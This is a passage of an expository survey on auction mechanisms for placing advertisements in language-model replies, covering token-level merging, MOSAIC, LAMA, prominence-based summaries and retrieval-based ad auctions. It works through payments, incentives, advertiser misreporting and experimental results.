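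The reply has some force against subtle manipulation, because it's hard to work out which of 50,000 probabilities to change in the middle of a sentence. But an advertiser can exaggerate without working that out. It could square all of its model's probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, which would turn (0.8, 0.2) into (0.94, 0.06). In the example, that would cut the cost of the same output from 0.097 to 0.067. The advertiser could apply this change to every token automatically, or get a similar effect by instructing its model to name the brand early and often. It's less certain that the advertiser would gain over a whole text, since exaggerated preferences about style might make the text worse, but it could test this.

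An auctioneer can make misreporting harder by running the models itself. In their demonstration, Dütting and colleagues prompted one base model differently for each advertiser. If the auctioneer also wrote the prompts, or allowed only facts that it could check, an advertiser could falsify little. But the auctioneer would then be deciding which preferences to attribute to each advertiser.

### The airline and the resort

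Dütting and colleagues tried the auction with a modified version of Google's Bard that gave them access to the token probabilities. They invented two brands, Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort, and asked for one-sentence advertisements about Hawaii. They varied Alpha's share of the total bids in nine steps from 1 to 0 and published one result for each step.

Linear merging named both brands when Alpha's share was between 0.4 and 0.75. At 0.6, the text offered a flight with Alpha and a week at the Beta resort "for just $1000". Log-linear merging named both only at 0.45 and 0.5, and named a single brand at higher and lower shares. These thresholds are rough, because another random draw at the same bids could have given a different text. Still, the results fit how the rules work, since log-linear merging needs words that both models find likely, which leaves less room for a text that serves two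 brands.

The prompts mentioned no prices or discounts, so the $1000 price was made up, as was a 20% discount on flights in some of the log-linear results. An advertiser that bids for such a text risks having it contain an offer nobody approved.

A second test used two competitors, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort. Neither rule named both in one advertisement, but with equal bids linear merging produced the nonexistent "Gamma Resort", and when Gamma's share was 0.45 it produced "Beta Hotel". At 0.4 it went back to recommending Gamma Hotel, although Beta was the higher bidder. Log-linear merging switched cleanly from Gamma to Beta between 0.5 and 0.45. Dütting and colleagues expect training for the task to eliminate the wrong names.

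The names probably went wrong because linear merging picks an advertiser separately for each token and keeps no record of earlier picks. It can take "Gamma" from one advertiser's model and "Resort" from the other's.

### From one token to a whole text

Dütting and colleagues note that their theoretical results focus on "a single step in the generation process". Advertisers care about the finished text, and good incentives at every step don't guarantee good incentives for the whole text.

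Soumalias and colleagues describe what economists call the exposure problem. An advertiser might win every token of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" but lose the next one, which would have been its name, and so have paid for a sentence that promotes somebody else. A single "not" later in the text could also reverse the meaning of everything it has bought.

A two-token text can show how this affects bidding. An airline earns 10 cents if the text is "Fly Alpha" and nothing otherwise. A hotel's model always starts with "Stay", but continues with "to" if the first token is "Fly". The hotel bids 10 on each token, and the auctioneer uses linear merging and critical-bid payments.

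If the text so far is "Fly", the airline does best to bid its full value of 10 cents on the second token. It then gets "Alpha" half the time and pays 1.93 cents on average, for an expected gain of 3.07 cents. "Fly" is therefore worth only 3.07 cents to the airline as the first token. If it bids 10 on that token as well, it loses 0.40 cents on average over the whole text, whereas a bid of 3.07 gains it 0.39. But if the hotel had planned to drop out after the first token, "Fly" would have been worth the full 10 cents and the airline should have bid 10. Because the best bid for the first token depends on what a rival will do later, the critical-bid payment is strategyproof for each token on its own but not for the whole text.

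An advertiser's model doesn't help with this problem, because it only provides a distribution for the next token given the text so far. It will produce a fluent continuation even if that text has already ruined the advertiser's message, and the auction will charge the advertiser for moving the output towards that continuation.

Soumalias and colleagues also object that an advertiser's spending grows with the length of the text. If all 200 tokens of a reply were as contested as in the example with A and B, advertiser 1 would pay about 19 instead of 0.097. Tokens on which the models agree cost nothing, but an advertiser doesn't know how many will be contested when it bids. It may also benefit no more from a longer text than from a shorter one. Feizi and colleagues add that bidding on every token takes more communication than bidding on a finished text.

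Merging token by token can also give different texts from merging whole texts. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". To find endings that fit both, they multiplied the two sets of probabilities, much as log-linear merging does with equal bids. Multiplying at every token favoured endings like "a great guy.", because "a" is a likely next word after either opening. Multiplying the probabilities of complete endings favoured "Carl Sagan.", who was both a physicist and an author. They then measured how likely each ending was after "My favorite physicist and author is". Those probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with the results of merging whole endings, but only 0.090 with the results of merging token by token. An auctioneer who merges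 each token as intended may therefore still not get the compromise it wants. The same risk arises without money, for example when Blair and Larson build a group's statement token by token.

### Auctions that keep track of the whole reply

In *Token-Level Advertising*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose the Latent Advertiser Mixture Auction (LAMA), a token-by-token auction with incentives that hold over the whole reply. One advertiser wins each reply and gets, for example, a link from its brand name to its website. Each advertiser places a monetary value on winning with any given finished reply. Before each token, it reports how valuable its prospects would be after every possible next token, taking into account the replies that might follow and a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the reference model.

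As in linear merging, the platform draws an advertiser at random and then a token from the distribution that would be best for that advertiser, but it updates the advertisers' weights by Bayes' rule after every token. Suppose Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort start with equal weights, and the next word is "Gamma", which has a probability of 0.9 under Gamma's distribution and 0.01 under Beta's. Gamma's weight rises to about 0.99, so the next word will almost certainly come from Gamma's distribution, which makes "Gamma Resort" very unlikely.

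To stop advertisers from changing their story midway, the platform keeps a record of each advertiser's reported prospects. New reports must be consistent with the recorded value V:

V = β · log Σ π(a) · exp(vₐ/β),

where π(a) is the reference model's probability for token a and vₐ is the advertiser's reported value after that token. Suppose β is 1, two tokens are equally likely, and the advertiser's true values after them are 2 and 0. Its recorded value is then 1.43. It can't now claim values of 3 and 0, which would imply a recorded value of 2.36. If it exaggerates one value, it has to understate the other.

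An advertiser pays an entry fee at the start, pays more when a token improves its expected position, and gets money back when a token worsens it. This deals with the exposure problem, because an advertiser that has paid for a promising opening gets a refund if later tokens make the sentence less favorable to it. In the practical version, the platform settles once at the end and only the winner pays.

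Liu and colleagues prove that if an advertiser has been honest up to any point in the text, staying honest is optimal from then on, whatever its rivals do within the rules. The proof assumes that advertisers see the text but not each other's reports. An honest advertiser also never expects to lose by taking part. With n advertisers, welfare, counting the penalty for departing from the reference model, is at most β · log n below the best possible, or about 1.1β with three. A smaller β tightens this bound but weakens the penalty that protects the user.

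To get these results, LAMA gives up the joint advertisement. Because of the Bayesian updating, it produces each combination of reply and winner exactly as often as if the platform drew one advertiser at the start and generated the whole reply from that advertiser's distribution. An airline and a resort would therefore appear together only if one of them already wanted to mention the other. The model also assumes that losing advertisers get nothing from the reply and that no reply has a negative value, so an advertiser that would pay to keep praise for a rival out of the text cannot do so.

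Advertisers could hardly calculate the required reports themselves, so in practice the platform trains a model to estimate them on the advertisers' behalf. The proof covers only exact reports, and advertisers have to trust the platform's estimates.

Liu and colleagues tested LAMA on search queries about workouts, holidays and cars, with three advertisers for each topic and values predicted by a model.

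| Auction | Welfare | Revenue | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 0.521 | 0.831 | 66.5 |
| Second-price auction among the advertisers' preferred replies | 0.508 | 0.750 | 65.6 |
| MOSAIC | 0.439 | 0.527 | 60.4 |

LAMA did much better than MOSAIC, which chooses among complete replies. But the plain second-price auction also works with complete replies, and it came close to LAMA on welfare. Most of LAMA's lead over MOSAIC may therefore come from better candidate texts rather than from working token by token. The quality score is also an unreliable measure of what users gain. Replies from the reference model without advertising influence scored lowest, at about 53, presumably because the score includes how natural and accurate the advertising is.

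Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* that bidding on tokens disrupts the coherence of a text, and they propose selling influence over the model's internal activity instead. They first identify neurons, small units inside the model, that make it more likely to name a particular brand. An advertiser buys a number of these neurons, and the platform amplifies them at every token while the model writes as usual. Amplifying more neurons makes the model recommend the brand more strongly.

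The advertiser reports its value per click once for the whole reply. The platform draws up a menu of influence strengths and their prices, which depends on rivals' bids but not on the advertiser's own. The menu always includes no influence at a price of zero. The platform then picks the option that is worth the most to the advertiser after payment, based on its reported value. Since its report can't change the menu, the advertiser has no reason to misreport its value.

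This guarantee depends on the platform's predictions of how the click-through rate rises with the number of neurons. Yun and colleagues assume that an advertiser's clicks depend only on its own neurons, and they found little interference between brands in their experiments. But they estimated the click-through rates from a language model's ratings of the replies, not from real users' behaviour. As in other auctions based on clicks, errors in these rates could make misreporting profitable.

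## Selling influence over whole replies

An auctioneer can avoid the exposure problem by selling influence over whole replies instead of single tokens. In MOSAIC, the auction by Soumalias and colleagues, the platform generates several complete replies, scores each using the advertisers' rewards, and shows the user one of them. An advertiser therefore can't end up paying for the first half of a sentence that goes on to promote someone else. MOSAIC's proof that honesty is optimal also covers everything advertisers report about their rewards, whereas the proof for the token auction covers only their bids.

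### How the platform chooses a reply

MOSAIC's objective is the standard training objective described earlier, with the advertisers' total reward R(y) in place of a single owner's and τ in place of β as the weight of the KL penalty. If q is again the reference model's distribution, the best distribution over replies is

p\*(y) = q(y) · exp( R(y)/τ ) / Z.

Training a model to follow p\* for every query and every set of advertisers would cost far too much. The platform approximates it in five steps:

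1. Draw M candidate replies from a generating model g.
2. Get every advertiser's reward for every candidate, and add them up.
3. Give each candidate the weight q(y)/g(y) · exp(R(y)/τ).
4. Draw one candidate with probability proportional to its weight, a rule known as softmax.
5. Charge each advertiser.

The ratio q(y)/g(y) corrects for the choice of generating model. Using the reference model would make the ratio 1, but that model rarely names a brand, so advertisers would rarely get the mentions they want. Soumalias and colleagues therefore add the advertisers' names and short descriptions to the prompt and ask the model to try to mention them. If this makes a reply ten times as likely as under the reference model, the ratio cuts its weight to a tenth. At τ = 1, an extra 2.3 units of total reward would offset that reduction.

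Suppose a user asks how to learn an instrument online, and a music school and an instrument shop bid to influence the reply. The platform draws three candidate replies: the first recommends the school, the second recommends the shop, and the third mentions both. The ratio q/g is the same for all three, so each would have a one-in-three chance of being chosen if nobody bid. Rewards are in cents and τ is 1.

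| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School's reward | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shop's reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.422 |
| Probability without the school | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 |

The school's expected reward is 2 × 0.422 + 0.422 = 1.267 cents.

As the number of candidates M grows, the distribution of the chosen reply converges to p\*, provided that the generating model can produce every reply the reference model can. The error shrinks as 1/√M. But the bound Soumalias and colleagues prove for the whole distribution also requires the number of candidates to grow with the square of the number of possible texts. For replies of a hundred tokens, that would be more than 10⁹⁰⁰ candidates, so only experiments can show whether a small sample is enough.

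### Cyclic monotonicity and the payment

Myerson's condition applies when an advertiser reports one number, but here it reports one for every candidate, so cyclic monotonicity replaces that condition. To define it, we hold the other advertisers' reports fixed and consider several possible types of advertiser, each with different rewards. Each type gets the distribution that its honest report would produce, and we add up the types' expected rewards. The rule is cyclically monotone if passing the distributions round in a circle, so that each type gets its neighbour's, never raises this total.

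If moving the distributions round the circle raised the total, no payments could make honesty optimal. The payments would move with the distributions and their sum would stay the same, so at least one type would gain by imitating its neighbour. The rule from the background section that gave 80% of the space to a bid of 4 and 30% to a bid of 6 fails this test, since swapping the shares raises the total from 5 to 6. Jean-Charles Rochet showed in 1987 that the condition is also sufficient, meaning that suitable payments exist for every rule that meets it.

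MOSAIC's rule meets it because the softmax probabilities are the slopes of a convex function,

W = τ · log Σ wⱼ · exp( Rⱼ/τ ),

where Rⱼ is the total reward for candidate j and wⱼ is its ratio q/g, rescaled so that the ratios add up to 1. If an advertiser raises its reported reward for one candidate slightly, W rises at a rate equal to that candidate's probability. For honesty to be optimal, an honest advertiser's expected utility must equal W plus a constant that its own report can't affect. Its payment is whatever remains of its expected reward.

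The constant matters a great deal in practice. If it were zero, every advertiser would get the same utility, 1.76 cents in the example. That would include a VPN company with no interest in music, which would collect 1.76 cents from the platform just for turning up. Soumalias and colleagues warn that such free riders would also clutter the prompt and make the candidates worse for everyone. They therefore add an offset, which subtracts the utility an advertiser would have had if it had reported zero for every candidate. Its expected utility becomes

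τ · log Σ p₋ᵢ(yⱼ) · exp( rᵢ(yⱼ)/τ ),

where rᵢ is its reward and p₋ᵢ is the distribution without its report. For the school this is log(0.155 · e² + 0.422 + 0.422 · e) = 1.0, so it pays 0.267 cents and keeps 1.0. The VPN company pays nothing and gets nothing.

If the school doubles its report to (4, 0, 2), the probability of reply 1 rises to 0.705 and the school's true expected reward rises to 1.670. But its payment also rises, to 0.854, leaving it with a net reward of only about 0.82.

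### MOSAIC is a VCG auction on a short list

Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG because it may stop being strategyproof if the auctioneer can't find the best possible text. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011), Nisan and Ronen show that for a wide range of problems, VCG loses its good properties when a faster, suboptimal algorithm picks the outcome.

But the argument doesn't apply to VCG on a list that the auctioneer has fixed in advance, and MOSAIC with its offset is exactly that. Once the candidates are fixed, softmax gives the true optimum of the objective, with the penalty measured against the weights wⱼ. The maximum is W. Write W₋ᵢ for the maximum without advertiser i's rewards. If a larger penalty counts as a loss to the others, the VCG rule gives

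payment = W₋ᵢ − ( W − Σ pⱼ · rᵢ(yⱼ) ).

The advertiser's utility, its expected reward minus this payment, is W − W₋ᵢ. Writing out the two logarithms gives MOSAIC's utility with the offset, so the payments are identical.

In the example, W is 1.763 and W₋ᵢ for the school is 0.763. Adding the school lowers the shop's expected reward from 0.845 to 0.578 and leaves the penalty at 0.081, so the school pays 0.267, exactly the shop's loss. If the school were the only bidder, it would still pay 0.266 for pulling the reply away from the reference model. MOSAIC can therefore earn revenue from a single advertiser without a reserve price.

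In *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, Huang and Kannan (2012) proved that choosing from any fixed set of outcomes by softmax is strategyproof with VCG-style payments. They wanted to keep bids private, so their objective rewards randomness, whereas MOSAIC's penalises distance from a reference model. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) describes the payments as VCG with an extra player who values only randomness. In MOSAIC, the extra player values closeness to the reference model.

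This way of choosing replies leaves a designer little freedom over payments. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the same objective for groups that share a trained model. They proved that, with a KL penalty, any two payment rules that make honesty optimal differ only by a term that the participant's own report can't affect. In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) derived the corresponding payment over all possible texts but rejected it because it requires too much computation. MOSAIC avoids this problem by working with a sample.

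A poor list of candidate replies therefore lowers welfare but leaves advertisers with no reason to misreport. If all three candidates had offered general advice worth nothing to either advertiser, both advertisers would still have reported honestly, paid nothing and gone unmentioned, even if the platform had failed to sample an excellent reply.

The auction is also open to collusion, like any VCG auction. If the school reports that reply 3 is worth 2 cents to it rather than 1, its utility falls from 1.0 to 0.88, but the shop's rises from 0.45 to 0.65. Together they gain about 0.07 cents at the platform's expense, and the shop could compensate the school for its loss.

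Small errors in the rewards do less damage. Sun and colleagues show that if the reward the mechanism uses for each text is always within ε of the reward a participant reported, that participant can gain at most 2ε by lying.

### When advertisers influence the list

The proof that MOSAIC is strategyproof takes the candidate replies as given. But in the version of MOSAIC that works well, the platform generates these replies from a prompt that contains the advertisers' own descriptions, so an advertiser can affect the candidates before it reports any rewards.

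An advertiser keeps W − W₋ᵢ, and its description can change both terms. It may gain from a list of replies that is worse for everyone, as long as W₋ᵢ falls by more than W. Suppose the school words its description so that the model replaces reply 2, which recommends the shop, with a useless reply worth nothing to either advertiser, and both advertisers then report their rewards honestly.

| | Original list | Altered list |
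|---|---|---|
| Welfare (W) | 1.763 | 1.660 |
| Welfare without the school (W₋ᵢ) | 0.763 | 0.453 |
| School's payment | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| School keeps | 1.000 | 1.207 |

The school gains 0.21 cents although welfare falls by 0.10. Its payment drops because the platform now compares the outcome with a worse alternative.

Soumalias and colleagues assume that advertisers' descriptions will be "easily verifiable and factually accurate", and compare them to the descriptions advertisers write for search engines. Fact-checking would stop false claims, but an advertiser could still choose which true facts to mention and how insistently to word them. Advertisers would find it hard to predict how one phrase in a prompt will change 20 sampled replies, but one that takes part in thousands of auctions can try different wordings and keep the most profitable.

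The platform could write the descriptions itself. It could also calculate W₋ᵢ from a separate list, generated without advertiser i's description. The school could then no longer affect the amount that the platform subtracts, so the altered list would cost it 0.10 cents. Sun and colleagues face a similar choice when they estimate how a model would have turned out without one participant. Comparing against versions saved during the main training run takes little extra compute, but the proof of honesty no longer holds, because the participant's report influenced those versions. A separate, shorter run on the other participants' reports preserves the proof but can produce negative payments. Separate lists of replies could also produce negative payments, and the platform would have to generate a new list for every advertiser.

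### Why some advertisers end up below zero

A losing bidder in an ordinary auction gets nothing, but an advertiser that loses an auction for a chatbot's reply may be harmed, because the reply may recommend its rival. This is why MOSAIC can't guarantee everyone a utility of at least zero and stay strategyproof, a result by Soumalias and colleagues mentioned earlier. Strategyproofness fixes each advertiser's utility up to a constant. Because rewards can be arbitrarily negative, keeping utility from falling below zero would require a constant that is infinite or depends on the advertiser's own report. If it depended on the report, advertisers would exaggerate their losses to get more compensation.

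MOSAIC is "almost" individually rational because it gives two guarantees that are weaker than full individual rationality. An advertiser with zero reward for every candidate reply pays nothing and has a utility of exactly zero. An advertiser with no negative rewards has an expected utility of at least zero.

An advertiser deciding whether to take part should, however, compare its utility with what it would get by staying out, rather than with zero. If the school's rewards were all 3 cents lower, at −1, −3 and −2, the probabilities and its payment would stay the same, and its utility would be −2.0. But if it stayed out, the shop's bid alone would determine the reply, and the school would get −2.27. With a fixed list, the formula for an honest advertiser's utility never gives less than its expected reward under p₋ᵢ, which is what it would get by staying out. So MOSAIC is individually rational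 in the sense that no honest advertiser is worse off on average for taking part. This isn't guaranteed if staying out would also have changed the list.

Even an advertiser with positive rewards can lose on a single reply. The school pays 0.267 cents before the draw, and 15.5% of the time the user sees reply 2, which recommends only the shop. The platform can avoid this by instead charging the school about 21% of its reported reward for the reply drawn: 0.42 cents for reply 1, nothing for reply 2 and 0.21 cents for reply 3. The school's average payment is still 0.267 cents, so its incentive to report its rewards honestly doesn't change.

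### Tests with a small model

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC on 50 user queries with two invented advertisers each, running every query with 25 random seeds. The reference model was Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023. The rewards were log ratios, so the reported revenue isn't an amount of money.

The version that used the advertisers' descriptions chose replies from only four candidates that were more probable under p\* than those the version without them chose from 20. With 20 candidates, it almost reached the level that the experimenters expected from p\* itself. Without the descriptions, extra candidates didn't raise the advertisers' rewards and may have lowered them slightly. The welfare guarantee did little for advertisers when the list contained no replies they wanted.

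The evidence of convergence is indirect. The experimenters couldn't draw replies from p\*, which would have required training a model for every query, so they estimated the benchmark from the reference model's replies. They also compared only average log probabilities, and an auction that returned the same typical reply every time could match the average even though its distribution of replies was far from p\*. The models skipped the least likely tokens at each step, so the generating model may have been unable to produce some replies that the theorem requires.

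As intended, advertisers who contributed more tended to end up with higher utility under the offset. The correlation between an advertiser's reward and its utility was 0.8 with the offset and 0.4 without it. Advertisers gained on average from taking part when the prompt included their descriptions. That result also depends on an approximation, because the experimenters used candidate replies that happened not to name an advertiser to estimate what it would have got by staying out.

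Results were similar with five and ten advertisers and with another small model, flan-t5-large. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen replies named fewer of the advertisers, which suggests that the auction was filtering out replies that forced in every brand. But the replies were still less probable under the reference model than its own replies, and no users rated them. One sample reply credited InstaTune, a shop "selling musical instruments and learning aids", with apps, software and games that its description didn't mention. MOSAIC does nothing to prevent such claims unless an advertiser or the reference model gives them a low score.

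Generating one reply took 12 seconds on a single graphics processor, and generating 20 took about 60. The platform can generate them in parallel to shorten the user's wait, but it still has to pay for the computing. This cost grows with the number of advertisers, as Han and Dai (2026) object in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, but it depends much more on the number of candidates. Generating a 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the generating model, while each additional advertiser needs only one run of its own model to score it. With 20 such candidates, going from two advertisers to ten raises the total from 4,060 runs to 4,220.

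### Advertisers who know something about the user

MOSAIC treats advertisers only as a source of bias, and the reference model as the best guide to what the user wants. But a travel company may know from its bookings what people who ask a certain question tend to enjoy. Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) ask in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* whether a platform can get advertisers to reveal such information along with their preferences.

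In their main example, the outcome is a single number x, such as how adventurous a holiday the reply recommends. The user's ideal is ω, which nobody knows for certain. Advertiser i wants x to be ω + θᵢ, where θᵢ is its bias, and its payoff is −(x − θᵢ − ω)². With two advertisers, the best x is the average of their biases plus the best estimate of ω from their combined information.

An advertiser that wants a higher x can report a larger bias, or it can claim to have evidence that users like adventure. Bias should cost money because it hurts the other advertiser, while good evidence helps both. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if payments depend only on reports, no payment rule deters both lies while always selecting the best outcome. The payment rules that make advertisers honest about their preferences don't overlap with those that make them honest about their evidence.

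They solve this by delaying the final payment until the platform has seen how users respond, for example through clicks, follow-up questions or time spent reading. The platform then applies VCG using its own later estimate of ω instead of the advertisers' reports. If it eventually learns ω exactly, an advertiser in the example pays (θ₁ − θ₂)²/4 on average for its bias and receives the square of how far its information moved the estimate of ω. If its bias differs from its rival's by 2 and its information moved the estimate by 1.5, it pays 1 and receives 2.25, so the platform pays it 1.25 on balance.

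For text with a KL penalty, an advertiser again keeps W − W₋ᵢ on average, with both terms now calculated over all possible texts. Calculating W₋ᵢ also means removing the advertiser's information from the reference model. The guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness because honesty is optimal only if the other advertisers are honest too, since false evidence from one of them would mislead everybody. The guarantee is also only approximate if the platform's later estimate is noisy, unless the estimate is right on average and payoffs are linear in ω. Bergemann and colleagues show that the possible gain from lying shrinks to zero as the data improve.

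Getting the right data may be the hardest part. Suppose company A earns $6 per click with a true click-through rate of 1%, and company B earns $4 per click with a rate of 2%. B should win, because showing it is worth 8 cents and showing A is worth only 6. If each company reports its own rate and the winner pays the loser's value per click, A can claim a rate of 3% and win. It then pays $4 per click, or 4 cents per showing on average, and keeps 2 cents. To charge A the correct 8 cents, the platform has to know B's click-through rate, which it can't learn from a user who never saw B. Similarly, the platform learns little from a user's reaction to one reply about how that user would have reacted to the other candidates, so it would need data from other conversations or outside sources.

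### Choosing a source for each part of the reply

Han and Dai keep MOSAIC's softmax and KL penalty but ask advertisers to report only a value per click. The reference model writes the reply in segments, which could be sentences or paragraphs. Before each segment, the platform collects the advertisements and some organic content, such as an encyclopedia page, and rates the relevance of each. The auction then picks one of these sources, and the model writes the segment from it.

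Each advertisement has a reserve price equal to the value of the organic content divided by the advertisement's relevance. Suppose the organic content's relevance and value are both 0.6. An advertisement with a relevance of 0.3 then needs a bid of at least $2 per click, and one with a relevance of 0.1 needs at least $6. If the first advertiser bids $4 and the second $5, only the first qualifies. With a penalty weight of 1, the first advertisement's chance of selection is 49%, compared with 33% on relevance alone. Its advertiser pays $2.33 per click under Myerson's formula.

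The auction is strategyproof and gives every honest advertiser a payoff of at least zero, because it assumes that an advertiser neither gains nor loses from a segment based on someone else's content. This assumption removes the participation problem by ruling out the harm that causes it. The guarantees apply to each segment separately and require click-through rates to be proportional to the relevance ratings. Han and Dai report that, in tests, the auction earned more revenue per advertisement than an earlier segment-by-segment auction without organic content, and produced replies closer to those the model gives without advertising.

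*Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) applies a related idea to pictures, generating banners that blend several advertisers' content. The auction achieves higher welfare than one that gives the whole banner to a single winner, but it is only approximately truthful.

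## Auctioning prominence and leaving the wording to the model

MOSAIC must write and score many replies to show one. A platform can avoid most of that work by holding the auction first. The bids then determine which advertisers appear and how prominently, and a language model writes a single text to match. Advertisers report only their value per click, so Myerson's conditions apply again. But the auction can only assign prominence, and whether more prominence brings more clicks depends on what the model writes.

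### Auction, writer and click predictor

*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-part system that summarises several advertisements in one paragraph. The auction gives each advertiser a prominence between 0 and 1, and the prominences add up to at most 1. The writer, a language model, uses the prominences and the advertisers' own texts to write the summary. The click predictor estimates each advertisement's click-through rate at each prominence, and the auction uses these estimates to divide the space and set prices.

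The system as a whole is strategyproof if the payments follow Myerson's formula, with the predicted click-through rate as the amount an advertiser receives, and three conditions hold:

- **Monotone auction.** A higher bid never lowers an advertiser's prominence.
- **Monotone writer.** More prominence never lowers an advertiser's click-through rate, averaged over the texts the model might write.
- **Unbiased predictor.** The predicted rate at each prominence equals the true average over those texts.

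The last two conditions concern averages, so an occasional clumsy summary does no harm. Dubey and colleagues also want readers to give each advertisement attention in proportion to its prominence, a property they call faithfulness. Honest bidding doesn't require this, but a platform that wants to maximise welfare has to know how prominence translates into clicks.

They prove that any strategyproof mechanism whose text depends only on the ratios between bids can be rebuilt as a monotone auction followed by a monotone writer. However, the writer in the proof computes the bid ratios from the prominences and then produces the text the original mechanism would have produced. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model with a prompt can serve as the writer.

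### Dividing sixty words

In the main example, prominence is an advertisement's share of a word limit. The model shortens each advertisement separately, and the platform lists the results in order. An advertisement's click-through rate is the product of three factors: its base rate (when shown alone and in full), a discount for its position, and sᵝ, where s is its share of the words and β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, an advertisement with four times as many words gets twice as many clicks in the same position.

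Write eᵢ for advertiser i's bid times its base rate and position discount. The auction chooses the shares that maximise Σ eᵢ · sᵢᵝ. At the best division, an extra word is worth the same to every advertiser, which gives

sᵢ = eᵢᵅ / Σ eⱼᵅ, with α = 1/(1 − β).

Three advertisers compete for 60 words in reply to the query "Learning golf". The score is the bid times the base rate, the position discounts are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and α is 2.

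| | Score | After discount | Squared | Share | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners' clinics | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.416 | 0.417 | 25 |
| Video lessons | 0.641 | 0.577 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 20 |
| Youth programme | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 15 |

The clinics' score is less than 5% above the youth programme's, but the clinics get two-thirds more words, mostly because squaring magnifies the position discounts. If the scores are in dollars, the clinics' clicks are worth 41.6 cents per summary. The clinics' presence lowers the value of the other two advertisers' clicks from 84.8 to 58.3 cents, so the clinics pay the difference, 26.5 cents.

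Giving each advertiser 20 words would lose only about 0.5% of the total value here, but the loss is larger when bids differ widely. With scores of 0.764, 0.710 and 0.113, the auction gives the advertisers 35, 25 and 0 words, and an equal division would lose about 14%.

Dubey and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 invented queries, each with two to four invented advertisements. They compared it with a position auction that gives every advertisement the same number of words, and with a greedy auction that shows advertisements in full until the space runs out. Their rule produced higher welfare than either, and the difference shrank as the word limit grew and fewer advertisements needed shortening.

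The experimenters simulated clicks instead of collecting them from real users. They scored how much of the original advertisement survived in the summary, generated clicks from that score raised to the power β, and set α to match β. The test therefore shows how much the rule gains if readers behave roughly as its designers assumed. A platform would have to estimate β from its own users.

### If the writer ignores the assigned prominence

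Suppose the model treats every advertiser the same regardless of the auction's outcome, and the click predictor has learned this. Then a higher bid brings no additional clicks, so payments under Myerson's formula are zero. Bidding honestly is still optimal, but the platform earns no money.

If the predictor is based on word counts that the model doesn't follow, honest bidding is no longer optimal. Suppose the model writes 20 words for each golf advertiser, but the platform still bases its prices per click on 25, 20 and 15 words. An honest bid then leaves the clinics with 13.5 cents per summary. If they halve their bid, they drop to third place and lose 19% of their clicks, but their price per click falls by 62%, so they keep 22.8 cents.

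If extra prominence makes readers click less, no payment rule can make honest bidding optimal. A platform that notices this can cap prominence at the level where clicks peak.

Word limits are the easiest instruction to check. By a simple count, the first set of golf summaries has 24, 19 and 15 words against targets of 25, 20 and 15, and the second has 33 and 24 against 35 and 25. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, measures length error as the difference from the target divided by the target. By that measure, the golf summaries are off by at most 6%. However, there are only five summaries, and the prompt included three worked examples.

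Broader tests are less encouraging. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) cites several benchmarks on which even the best systems of the time often missed length or format requirements, and proposes having the model write a countdown as it generates the text. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested thirteen models and found that phrasing the limit negatively reduced compliance with exact word counts, but had no clear effect when the prompt allowed a range of 8 to 12 words. A platform writes its own prompts, so it can use the phrasing that works best. It can also count the words automatically and ask for another draft if the count is wrong.

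Prominence in a flowing reply is harder to control. Zhao and colleagues gave the bids to a model that had not been trained for the task and asked it to work the advertisements into its answer. In one example, it gave advertisements with bids of 100 and 41 about equal prominence. The model had to decide from the bids how prominent to make each advertisement, which is harder than following an assigned share.

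Images raise the same problem. *DiffAuction* (2026) auctions shares of exposure in a generated picture. Multiplying each product's contribution to the image by its share usually doesn't produce the intended exposure, because the contributions already differ in size. The method therefore rescales the contributions first and also describes the desired prominence in the prompt.

Even perfect control over words or pixels would not guarantee attention. Dubey and colleagues suggest checking faithfulness with a panel of readers but did not run such a test.

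### Auctions over retrieved advertisements

Many chatbots look up relevant documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues retrieve advertisements in the same way. They divide the reply into segments, such as sentences, and hold an auction for each one. The model then writes the segment around the winning advertisement.

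If bᵢ is an advertiser's bid per click and qᵢ is the relevance of its advertisement, its chance of winning is

xᵢ = bᵢ · qᵢ / Σ bⱼ · qⱼ.

In one test, a user asks for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Product | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookHaven | 3 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 54% |
| Velora | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 22% |
| MassMart | 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 13% |
| EspressoEdge | 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 11% |

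To produce these chances, the auctioneer multiplies each product by its own random factor and picks the highest result. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same factors. Suppose BookHaven draws a factor of 0.8, Velora draws 2.5, and the other two advertisers draw low factors. Velora wins 2.70 to 2.09 and pays 2.09/(0.36 × 2.5) = $2.32 per click. Averaged over all draws, BookHaven pays about $1.12 per click for its wins.

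For any given factors, this is a second-price auction with weighted bids, so bidding honestly is optimal even for an advertiser who knows the factors in advance. This is a stronger guarantee than MOSAIC's.

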